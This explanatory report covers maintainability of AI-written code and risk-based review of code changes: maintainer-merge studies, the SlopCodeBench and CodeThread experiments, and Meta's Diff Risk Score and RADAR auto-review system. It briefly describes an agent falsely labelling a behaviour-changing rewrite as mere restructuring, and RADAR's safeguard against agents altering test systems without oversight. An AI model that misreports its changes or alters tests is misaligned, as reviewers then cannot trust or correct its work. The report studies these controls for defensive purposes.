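| Cognitive complexity | 0 | 7 |
| Lines of code | 2 | 11 |
| Copied lines | 0 | 0 |
| Likely style warnings | None | Single-letter names, a loop that only fills a list with zeros |
| Dependencies on other parts of the program | 0 | 0 |
| **Result for 10 cents and 3 diners** | **[3, 3, 3]** | **[4, 3, 3]** |

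The version that loses a cent scores at least as well on every check. Replacing it with the correct one-line version shown earlier would worsen its score, because the fix would raise its cyclomatic complexity to 3.

Stricter thresholds would not help. Changing `<` to `<=` in that correct version makes one diner too many pay an extra cent, but leaves the complexity, length, duplication and dependencies unchanged. These tools have no oracle, because their input doesn't include the requirement that the shares add up to the bill. Style checkers catch some real faults, such as a misspelt variable name, but only mistakes that would be wrong in almost any program.

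Code can also behave correctly today and cause trouble later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to send all of a C++ program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the other lines directly to the standard error stream. Users get the same text either way. But if a developer later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest to the screen. A test of the current output can't reveal this, but it is grounds for rejecting the change under the task's rubric.

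### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes its tests. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

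The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or asked for revisions. METR did not tell them who or what had written the change, although they may have guessed from the style or recognised an old fix.

Reviewers can disagree about the same patch, so the study also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the pass rates on the benchmark's tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points.

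Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The merge figures count every patch that failed the tests as rejected. That seems reasonable, because the maintainers also looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

The maintainers could reject a patch for three main reasons: it didn't properly solve the problem, it broke something else, or its code quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The gap is therefore not a rate of faulty code. A maintainer might reject the ugly `split_bill` for code quality, but should reject the tidy one because it doesn't work correctly.

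The mix of problems in patches varied between models. Claude Opus 4 had many more patches whose only problem was code quality than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and fewer that failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models. Two models with the same merge rate could therefore produce very different numbers of faults.

Even the rejections for broken function are less certain than a failed test. METR had restored the projects to their state before each fix, so the maintainers could not run tests or linters and had to decide by reading whether a patch would break other code. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents.

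The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each made one attempt, while human developers usually get to revise their work after a review. METR expects better prompts and feedback would fix many of the quality problems. With so few reviewers, the reviewers' individual standards may also have strongly affected the results. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 points for pytest, which had a single reviewer.

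### Results for newer models

Later benchmarks cover newer models, but they use fixed grading criteria instead of asking maintainers to review each patch. Senior SWE-Bench reports a "basic" solve rate, which leaves out design preferences, and a "tasteful" one, which includes them. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results from July:

| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful as a share of basic |
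|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks by the basic standard but the fewest by the tasteful one, so a team that chose a model by the tasteful rate alone would rule out the one whose code worked most often.

The tasteful rate depends partly on a "taste judge", and judging taste automatically is difficult. *If coding is solved, what now?* (Sebastian, 2026), an essay by a developer at the software company Earendil, reports that using AI to judge code quality is common but rarely works. This is one practitioner's experience rather than a measurement, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences in scores that depend on such a judge.

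Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports October scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on criteria that open-source maintainers had written. Readers can't tell from these scores how much of the shortfall is due to poor maintainability, because a patch scores zero if it fails any essential requirement, whether of function or design. Some of the new criteria are plainly about behaviour, such as whether the agent fixed the same bug everywhere it occurred. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

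### Code that agents extend again and again

The METR study judged single patches, but poor structure tends to build up over many changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints. At every checkpoint, the agent received a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the previous conversation. In one problem, it first built a search tool for Python files, then added support for other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that designed the first version for Python alone would have to rework much of it later.

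The specifications described only the program's behaviour, so the agents had to choose the internal structure themselves. Orlanski and colleagues tracked two measures of the result. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either copies of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a "mass":

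mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function of 64 lines with a complexity of 12, and four functions of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 12 × √64 = 96, and each small one has a mass of 3 × √16 = 12, so erosion is 96 / 144, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into several simple ones could reduce erosion to zero without changing the program's results.

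Agent code had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 open-source Python repositories. Its verbosity was 0.44, compared with 0.19 for the repositories. Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240, partly by writing the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

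The human comparison has some weaknesses. Many of the 137 patterns came from agent-written code, so they may miss wasteful habits more typical of people. The human code also came from existing projects of many sizes, while the agents started from nothing. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew about five times as fast in agent code, but the steps are hard to compare. Each agent step adds a whole feature, while the human steps are the intervals between up to 30 commits sampled at random from each project's history, and may cover much more or much less work.

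Better prompts improved the code from the start but mostly did not stop the decline. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid reduced erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36% across three GPT models. With that prompt, only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

Lower erosion did not appear to make the programs more correct. With that prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but the share of checkpoints where its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models, that share fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. This comparison may exaggerate the loss because the baseline was each model's best run with the plain prompt.

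Snorkel AI, a company that helped to fund the benchmark, publishes results for newer models:

| Code | Checkpoints passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human repositories | Not applicable | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
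| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |

Verbosity has fallen to around the human level in the best cases, but erosion has not clearly improved since GPT-5.5. Both models listed at two effort levels had less erosion at the higher level, while correctness rose slightly for one and fell slightly for the other.

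Code with a low verbosity score can still duplicate library functions. The German trade article *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu* (Dobler, 2026) reports that newer agents write better code but rebuild existing library functions in 73% to 100% of solutions. A tool that checks for copies only within the project would miss these duplicates, because the original is in the library.

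Agents also passed fewer of the essential tests as the problems went on. The benchmark can't show whether the worsening code structure caused these failures, because the later checkpoints also had more requirements. Finding out would require giving agents the same task on two versions of the code.

### Whether the next change succeeds

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran this kind of experiment with a framework called CodeThread. It turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

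1. **Rebuild the old code.** CodeThread removes the bodies of the relevant functions from a real project. An agent rewrites them from a description that a language model has drafted. The rewrite counts only if it passes the project's existing tests and doesn't already solve the later task.
2. **Make the next change.** The same agent then attempts the benchmark's original task twice, once on its own rewrite and once on the human code. The benchmark's tests judge both results.

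Tests can measure maintainability by comparing how often the same agent succeeds when it builds on human code and when it builds on agent code. If it succeeds less often on the agent code, that code is harder to build on, even if it looks tidy. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when agents built on agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
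|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agent code did worse in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but some of the differences amount to one or two tasks. The FeatBench row covers 16 tasks, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points is two tasks. The percentages imply that every difference in the Multilingual row is a single task. The Verified and Pro rows are more reliable because they cover more tasks.

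Across all the runs, agents succeeded on one version of the code and failed on the other in 454 cases. In about 292 of these they succeeded on the human version, and in about 162 on the agent version. Each agent tried each version only once, so many individual results are probably luck, but a split of nearly two to one is hard to explain by luck alone.

Patel and colleagues then used the 405 cases with complete data to look for features that predicted which version would win. In the next table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with a win for the human code, and 1 means no association.

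| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's rewrite changed input validation or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
| The next change added more lines on the agent code | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| Other models usually solved the task | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |
| The agent's rewrite had higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| It had higher cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
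| It had more operators and operands (Halstead volume) | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| It was longer | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |

None of the four static metrics for the rewritten code predicted the winner. The size of the next change did, but a reviewer can't know that size when reviewing the first change. A change in input validation or error handling is the only significant predictor that a reviewer could find in the first change and act on.

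### Why error handling mattered more than complexity

Suppose that the restaurant's original `split_bill` works out the basic share and the remainder first:

```python
def split_bill(total, n):
    q, r = total // n, total % n
    return [q + (1 if i < r else 0) for i in range(n)]
```

For zero diners, the division raises an error. An agent rewrites the function and adds a precaution:

```python
def split_bill(total, n):
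    n = max(n, 1)
    q, r = total // n, total % n
    return [q + (1 if i < r else 0) for i in range(n)]
```

The extra line changes a diner count of zero to one. The specification covers only tables with at least one diner, so both versions satisfy it and pass the same tests. The line adds no branch, so cyclomatic complexity stays at 3. Many reviewers would consider it good defensive programming.

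Later, somebody asks for the app to show a message when a waiter enters zero diners by mistake. An agent adds code that shows the message whenever `split_bill` raises an error. This works with the original function, but the rewrite doesn't raise an error for zero diners, so the app shows no message and charges the whole bill to a diner who doesn't exist.

Other code often relies on how a function fails, even when nobody has documented it. Static metrics can't detect that the two versions fail differently, because their structure is nearly the same. Tests that use only valid inputs also miss the difference. A differential test that also tries invalid inputs, such as zero diners, would expose it.

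Limited evidence supports this explanation. A language model categorized the rewrites, and a person who checked 50 of its labels for whether input validation or error handling had changed agreed with 48. Using a different model as the judge gave a similar result. But Patel and colleagues also examined 262 cases where the human version had won and the agent's rewrite behaved differently from the original. The judge traced only 54 of these failures (20.6%) to that difference, and most of the others remain unexplained.

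The experiment's design may also explain some of the differences. The agents worked from a model-written description of the missing functions, including their errors and edge cases, which could be wrong. The human code was the original, and the rest of the project had been developed around it.

The experiment also does not show that complexity is harmless. The confidence intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect, and the first step rewrote only three or four functions on average, so the two versions could not differ much. The experiment stopped after one further change, so it could not measure the slow build-up that Orlanski and colleagues observed. Only agents made that further change, and tangled code may affect human developers differently.

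### When to act on a warning

A maintainability warning is useful evidence of future faults when it points to something that a likely later change could break. A warning about copied code is one example, because a developer who repairs the faulty `split_bill` in the restaurant's app may leave a copy in the monthly accounts still losing cents. The `LOG_WARNING()` shortcut carries a similar risk. A reviewer can check such a warning by naming the later change and describing what would go wrong.

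The risk also depends on whether anybody will edit the code. The ugly `split_bill` could run unchanged for years if the rules for splitting a bill stay the same, and its tests would catch most mistakes if the rules change. It would deserve more attention if developers were about to add tips, discounts and several currencies.

Warnings about discarded errors or silent default values need a different response because they concern the code's behaviour. The reviewer should ask what the code is supposed to do with zero diners, add the answer to the specification and test it. If the test fails, the code has a fault and the team can block the change.

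A high complexity score alone is a poor reason to block a change. None of these studies identifies a level of complexity at which faults become likely, and CodeThread found no link between a single change's score and the success of the next one. Similarly, in Lu and colleagues' benchmark, poor style or readability usually lowers a patch's score without failing it. A steady rise in complexity over many changes is a better reason to set aside time for restructuring. Restructuring can itself introduce faults, so the team needs to rerun its behavioural tests afterwards.

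A clean report isn't enough reason to approve a change or skip testing it either, since the tidy `split_bill` would get one. Teams can find out which of their warnings deserve attention by checking whether flagged code in past changes later needed more fixes than similar code without a warning.

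## Estimating how risky a change is

No team can give every change its strongest checks and its best reviewer, so it has to decide which changes need them most. The usual basis for that decision is risk, the chance that a change causes harm multiplied by the size of the harm:

risk = probability of harm × size of harm.

Suppose an agent submits two changes to the restaurant's app. One edits a single line of the code that charges customers' cards, and the other rewrites 2,000 lines of documentation. The figures here are invented:

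| Change | Chance of a harmful mistake | Cost of the mistake | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line of payment code | 1% | $50,000 in refunds, fees and staff time | $500 |
| 2,000 lines of documentation | 20% | $100 in support time | $20 |

The payment edit carries 25 times the risk of the documentation edit, even though the documentation edit is 20 times as likely to contain a harmful mistake. Ranking the two by length would wrongly put the documentation edit first.

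The harm from a mistake depends on how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo the damage, and how long it goes unnoticed. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 real changes that each introduced a defect. The fix came a median of 88 days later, although it usually took only about 15 lines. In 129 cases, the program produced a wrong result without reporting an error.

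Eleven models completed 60.7% of the original tasks on average, but they did so while avoiding the later defect only 14.8% of the time. When the researchers described the defect to them, the average success rate was 91.2%. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the benchmark contains only tasks where a human developer had already made a mistake. But they are a reason to estimate the risk of a change even after it passes the tests for its own task.

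Most systems that produce a "risk score" estimate only the probability that a change will cause harm. For example, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, define risk as the likelihood that a change will introduce a defect. A team that uses such a score has to account for the size of the harm separately, most simply with fixed rules.

### Fixed rules and learned scores

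A fixed rule flags any change with a property that somebody chose in advance. The restaurant might flag every edit to files that handle payments, permissions or the deletion of data, because mistakes there can be expensive or permanent. Such a rule is easy to explain, and it works from the first day because it needs no record of past incidents. But it depends on somebody knowing where the dangerous code is. A rule about the `payments` folder would miss a change to `split_bill` if a developer had put that function in a folder of general utilities. It would also flag a corrected spelling in a comment inside the `payments` folder.

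A learned score comes from a model that finds patterns in past changes that caused harm. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at Meta. Meta restricts changes during "code freezes", short periods such as holidays when an outage would be especially damaging or few engineers are available to fix it. Experts in each area had listed the folders they considered most dangerous. The researchers checked how many past incidents those lists would have caught, then set two learned scores to flag the same share of changes as the lists did.

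| Method | Changes flagged | Incident-causing changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' folders | 27.3% | 38% |
| Score for each file | 27.3% | 56% |
| Score for the whole change | 27.3% | 60.8% |

Flagging changes at random would have caught about 27.3%, so the experts did only moderately better than chance. The best predictor in both models was whether an earlier change to the same files had caused an incident. This predictor was informative enough that the file score did at least as well as the more elaborate score when flagging up to 20% of changes.

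Rules are still useful, because this comparison counts every incident equally, however serious it is. A model also can't learn much about a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet. Meta uses both rules and risk scores. According to Adams and colleagues, its automated reviewer can't approve code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, however low the code's risk score.

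### How Meta built its Diff Risk Score

Meta's Diff Risk Score predicts whether a change will cause a production incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes its early versions.

The model learns from labelled examples. After every serious incident, Meta's staff investigate the cause and record the change that triggered it, if there was one. Few researchers have such records, so most start from a bug fix and guess which earlier change caused the bug. Mockus and colleagues warn that these guesses can be very inaccurate.

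Abreu and colleagues trained their models on 855,282 changes from one part of the company, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. They tested them on 181,052 later changes and 305 incidents. Testing on later changes matters because, in real use, a score has to predict risk before the outcome is known.

The version then in production was a logistic regression, a standard statistical model. The team had calculated almost 100 features and kept about a dozen, including these:

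| Subject | Features |
|---|---|
| The change | Lines added and deleted relative to the size of the file, number of files edited, whether it only creates new files |
| The files | Past incidents in the same file or folder, complexity, programming language, role in a critical service |
| The people | Whether the author created the file, how many changes the author has landed, how many people have edited the files |

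The model combines the features x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>k</sub> into a probability p:

z = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + b<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub>, and p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

Training chooses the weights, b. A feature with a positive weight raises the estimated probability, and one with a negative weight lowers it.

Because this model can't read code, it might give a high score to a change that only adds comments if an earlier change to the same file caused an incident. The team therefore tried language models, which received the change's title, its test plan and the edited code. During training, each example ended with a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it hadn't. The score for a new change is the probability that the model assigns to a 1.

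| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by logistic regression | Incidents caught by the best language model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 1.40 |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 1.52 |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 1.05 |

The best language model was trained on Meta's past changes as well as its code, and it outperformed a model more than twice its size that lacked this training. Training on incidents mattered even more. Without it, the same model caught only 22.6% of incidents at the 10% level, fewer than the regression. The model also outperformed the regression used in another part of Meta, catching 39.4% of 160 incidents there at the 10% level, compared with 26.3% for the regression.

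These results are mostly of historical interest because Meta has since moved to a larger model. In 2026, Adams and colleagues illustrated how the score works with an example in which flagging 10% of all changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. This is not a test result, so it is weak evidence of how much the score has improved.

The score seems to have helped in practice. Mockus and colleagues report that Meta held back only 16% of changes during its winter 2023 freeze. Developers landed 42% more changes than in the previous winter, and incidents fell by 52%. Other improvements between the two winters may explain part of these gains. The score covers only code. Meta (2025) names changes to configuration, the settings that control running software, as another large source of incidents, and has built separate models for them.

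### Why most flagged changes are harmless

Incidents are rare. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, put the share of changes that cause outages at about two in a thousand. This share is called the base rate. At that rate, 20 of every 10,000 changes would cause an incident. If a score flags the riskiest 1,000 and catches 60% of the incidents, the results look like this:

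| | Would cause an incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 8,992 | 9,000 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of incident-causing changes that the score flags, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that would cause an incident, here 12 out of 1,000, or 1.2%. The two are linked:

precision = recall × base rate / share of changes flagged.

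If the team flagged 1,000 changes, even a perfect score would have a precision of only 2%, because there are just 20 incidents to find. A flagged change is therefore probably harmless, but the flag is still worth taking seriously because flagged changes are 13.5 times as likely as the others to cause an incident.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a score, because one that never flagged anything would be right on 99.8% of changes and catch no incidents.

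Whether 988 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the team does about each flag. If every flagged change gets an extra 15 minutes of attention, that takes 250 hours in total. This is about 21 hours per incident if the extra attention prevents all 12, and 42 hours if it prevents half of them. Most companies would spend that time to avoid an outage that affects millions of people, but not to avoid a broken link. Because eight incidents came from unflagged changes, changes with low scores still need tests and a staged release.

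### Prime Video's much higher precision

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports far better figures from Amazon's streaming service Prime Video. About 93% of the commits its model flagged were risky (a precision of 0.926), and the model flagged about 79% of all risky commits (a recall of 0.788).

A precision figure is hard to interpret unless we know what share of the test commits were risky. If the test set had equal numbers of risky and safe commits, these results would mean that the model wrongly flagged 6.3% of the safe ones. But only about 5% of Prime Video's commits cause incidents. Among 1,000 ordinary commits, the model would catch 39 of the 50 risky ones and wrongly flag 60 of the 950 safe ones, so its precision would be about 40%.

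Kurup and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on 149 risky commits and 2,831 safe ones, which matches the 5% rate of risky commits in production. The model caught about 117 of the risky commits and raised about nine false alarms. At Meta's base rate of 0.2%, a model with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 32%.

The Prime Video model caught 79% of risky commits while flagging about 4% of all commits, whereas Meta's best model in 2024 caught 26% by flagging 5%. The companies' code and incidents differ, and Prime Video's test was probably easier. The researchers split the commits randomly into ten groups and tested the model on each group after training it on the other nine, so it could learn from commits made after the ones it had to predict. The risky commits also came from only 40 packages, so closely related commits may have appeared in both the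 training and test data. Kurup and colleagues plan to test the model on later commits and during live events, which will give a better idea of its precision.

The study is more informative about which features matter. Claude Sonnet 3.7 measured properties of the code such as complexity and nesting depth, style checkers counted violations, and a model built from many small decision trees used the results to make a prediction. The model scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when it used only the structure of the code, and 0.57 when it used only the size of the edit.

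This doesn't contradict the CodeThread experiment, in which complexity did not predict whether an agent's next change would succeed. CodeThread compared two versions of the same functions, while Prime Video's model compares different files, and the most complex files may just be the ones with the most important code.

Asking a general-purpose language model to judge whether a commit was risky worked much less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given six labelled examples, caught 78% of the risky commits, but it flagged about a quarter of all commits, and only 16% of those it flagged were risky. Newer models may do better, but a team should test one on its own past changes before relying on it.

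### Telling developers why a change looks risky

A developer who learns only that a change is among the riskiest 5% doesn't know what to check. Meta's review tool gives reasons, such as a very short test plan or past incidents in the same files. These reasons can mislead because they are associated with incidents but don't necessarily cause them. In Mockus and colleagues' data, changes with more reviewers and better-tested files were more likely to cause incidents, probably because engineers test and review dangerous code more carefully. A developer who removed a reviewer to lower the risk score would make the change less safe. The researchers could choose among closely related features, so they deployed a version that didn't suggest such steps.

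A language model's score is even harder to explain because the model has no list of weighted features. Liu and colleagues tried to explain the score using the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each piece of the input influenced the processing of the answer. Their tool adds up the weights for each block of edited lines and highlights the two blocks with the highest totals.

To test the highlighting, engineers marked the lines that had caused real outages. The highlighted blocks included at least one of those lines in 53.85% of cases and made up 26% of the edited lines on average. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests a sample of only about 26 changes, so the true rate could be quite different.

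Of 55 developer responses to the tool, 48 were negative, though people with complaints are more likely to respond. Some developers complained that it highlighted test files, automatically generated code or routine passages. The weights also can't show whether a passage raised or lowered the model's risk estimate. Because the highlights are wrong nearly half the time, they could draw attention away from the real fault.

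Paraspatki and colleagues ran a randomised trial of acting on the risk score, using 15,794 changes from Meta's riskiest 5%. Half went through the normal process, and the other half got an extra reviewer and a warning if the author tried to merge without dealing with the risk. With the extra steps, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes had a final version below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%.

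The trial measured the effect on the score, not on incidents. A score might fall because the author fixed a fault, or only because the author changed something the model uses, such as the wording of the test plan. Authors could also clear the warning by adding a way to switch the new code off safely. This can reduce the risk even if the score stays the same, because the code would be just as likely to fail but would do less harm.

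### Calibration and drift

To multiply a score by the size of the harm, a team needs the score to be a realistic probability. If scores are calibrated in this way, about 10 of every 1,000 changes with a score of 1% will cause incidents. Scores can rank changes well without being calibrated.

Scores from a model like Meta's need correcting before anyone reads them as probabilities. Incidents are so rare that Abreu and colleagues adjusted the training data to contain five safe changes for every risky one. A model trained on that mix will greatly overestimate the probability of an incident. The correction uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

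corrected odds = odds from the score × real odds of an incident / odds in the training data.

A score of 50% means odds of 1. The odds in the training data are 1/5 and the real odds are about 1/500, so the corrected odds are 1/100, or a probability of about 1%.

For many purposes, Meta uses percentiles of risk scores instead of probabilities of failure. Adams and colleagues explain that a threshold of P50 lets through the half of changes with the lowest scores. Percentiles work for ranking, but a team can't use them to tell whether a payment change has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of failing.

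Small teams will struggle to check whether risk scores are calibrated. If none of 300 low-scoring changes causes an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, five times Meta's average. A company with a few thousand changes a year may have only a handful of incidents to learn from, so it will probably do better with fixed rules and its own judgement of how much harm a mistake would do.

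Scores can also drift, becoming less accurate as code and working habits change. Human-landed changes at Meta roughly doubled in length within a year. If a model gives longer changes higher risk scores and the team flags everything above a fixed probability, the number of flags will rise. A percentile threshold would flag the same share of changes even if all of them had become more dangerous. In the example with 10,000 changes, suppose the number that would cause incidents doubled to 40 and recall stayed at 60%. The team would still flag 1,000 changes, but 16 incidents would get through instead of 8.

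Regular retraining helps, and Abreu and colleagues expect their models to need it. But an effective risk score also distorts the data used to train the next model. If a reviewer finds and fixes a serious fault in a flagged change, no incident follows, and the next model will learn to treat such changes as safe. Teams can avoid this by recording faults found in review as well as incidents.

### Author experience when an agent wrote the code

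Several of the regression's features are based on the assumption that the author of a change is a person who learns. Someone who has edited a file many times probably knows its pitfalls. If an agent writes the code, the developer's record may be a poor measure of how well the agent understood the file. The record can also grow very quickly, because a newcomer with several agents might land hundreds of changes in a month.

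Losing these features would probably make predictions only slightly worse. In Mockus and colleagues' model, the author's past edits to the same files barely improved the prediction once the other features were included. Neither the best language model in Abreu and colleagues' experiment nor Prime Video's model used any information about the author.

Experience may still matter, because a developer who knows the payment system is more likely to give the agent the right instructions and notice a wrong result. A feature that measured this would have to record whether someone with that knowledge had checked the code, not just who is listed as its author.

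For automated work, Meta tracks results by task instead of by author. Adams and colleagues describe saved sets of instructions for jobs such as removing unused code. Changes made with a set of instructions can qualify for automatic merging only if enough of its changes have landed in the previous 60 days, with no incidents and few reverts or rejections. A task's record is a better guide than the agent's overall record, since an agent that reliably deletes unused code may still be poor at editing payment code.

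A change doesn't deserve a higher risk score just because an agent wrote it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no link between agents' contributions and a higher risk of defects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted 1.1% of commits by the agent Claude Code, a rate 32% lower than for human commits. It also reports that when a person fixed a bug, the previous commit to the same file was by Claude Code only a third as often as Claude Code's share of all commits would predict.

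These results do not justify a lower score either. The previous commit to a file may have nothing to do with the bug, and counting only fixes by people leaves out faults that an agent later repaired. Agents may also get easier tasks or work on files that fewer people use. A team can make a fairer comparison by looking at agent and human changes of the same kind in the same part of its own code.

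## Deciding which changes a human must review

After ranking changes by risk score, a team still has to decide which ones can merge without human review. Adams and colleagues describe the fullest published procedure for this, Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). RADAR merges a change without human review if the change passes a series of checks, and otherwise sends it to a person.

### How RADAR routes a change

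A change from an AI agent goes through these steps:

1. RADAR identifies the source. It separates human authors from automated tools, and AI tools from fixed scripts that make the same mechanical edit in many places. Once engineers have approved a fixed script, its changes can merge without individual review.
2. It applies exclusions. Changes to open-source code, to code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and to anything that requires an additional review always go to a person.
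3. It compares the risk score with a threshold that depends on the source.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each edit into a safe or a risky category.
5. The automated builds and tests have to give acceptable results.
6. The change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails any step goes to human review. A human author whose change passes similar checks can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

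| Source | Risk scores that qualify | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script without AI | Any | Engineers have approved the script |
| Saved AI instructions on an approved list | Safest 50% | Clean 60-day record, daily cap |
| Other AI sources | Safest 20% | The same for saved instructions |
| Human author | Safest 5% by default | Suitable role and experience, a place on an on-call rota |

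Each set of saved instructions has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, depending on its record. Meta also keeps a blocklist of instructions that have caused incidents or deal with sensitive areas. Instructions with "test" in their name can't merge changes automatically either, to keep agents from altering the test system without human oversight.

People face the strictest threshold because a person's next change could be anything. A saved set of instructions repeats one narrow task, so its record is a reasonable guide to its next change.

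Parts of Meta can set their own risk thresholds. One has set its limit for automated changes so loosely that it effectively skips the risk score and depends on the quality of the AI reviewer. To approve a change, the reviewer must place every edit in a safe category with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a possible logic error or security flaw, sends the change to a person.

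Some of the safe categories are less safe than they sound. For example, an agent would describe replacing the correct `split_bill` with `[total // n] * n` as restructuring code without changing its behaviour. That description is false because the new code loses the remainder, which the AI reviewer has to detect. A team could require a differential test before accepting that label, since the test would fail on a bill of 1 cent for 2 diners.

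Added tests and defensive additions such as `n = max(n, 1)` also count as safe. However, a test that expects [3, 3, 3] for a 10-cent bill would fail after a correct fix, making the fix look like a mistake. In the CodeThread experiment, the best sign that the next change would fail was a first change that altered input validation or error handling.

### Testing the safety claim

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

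Much of that difference would exist even if RADAR's reviews found nothing, because RADAR selects changes that are safer to begin with. In the 2024 test by Abreu and colleagues, the half of changes that the regression model ranked as riskier contained 84.6% of the incidents. The safer half contained the other 15.4%, so its incident rate was about one-fifth of the riskier half's. When their best language model ranked the changes, the safer half's rate was about one-eighth of the riskier half's. Sorting by risk score alone could therefore account for a factor of five to eight in the fiftyfold difference. A better score, the exclusions and the simplicity of most automated edits could account for much of the rest.

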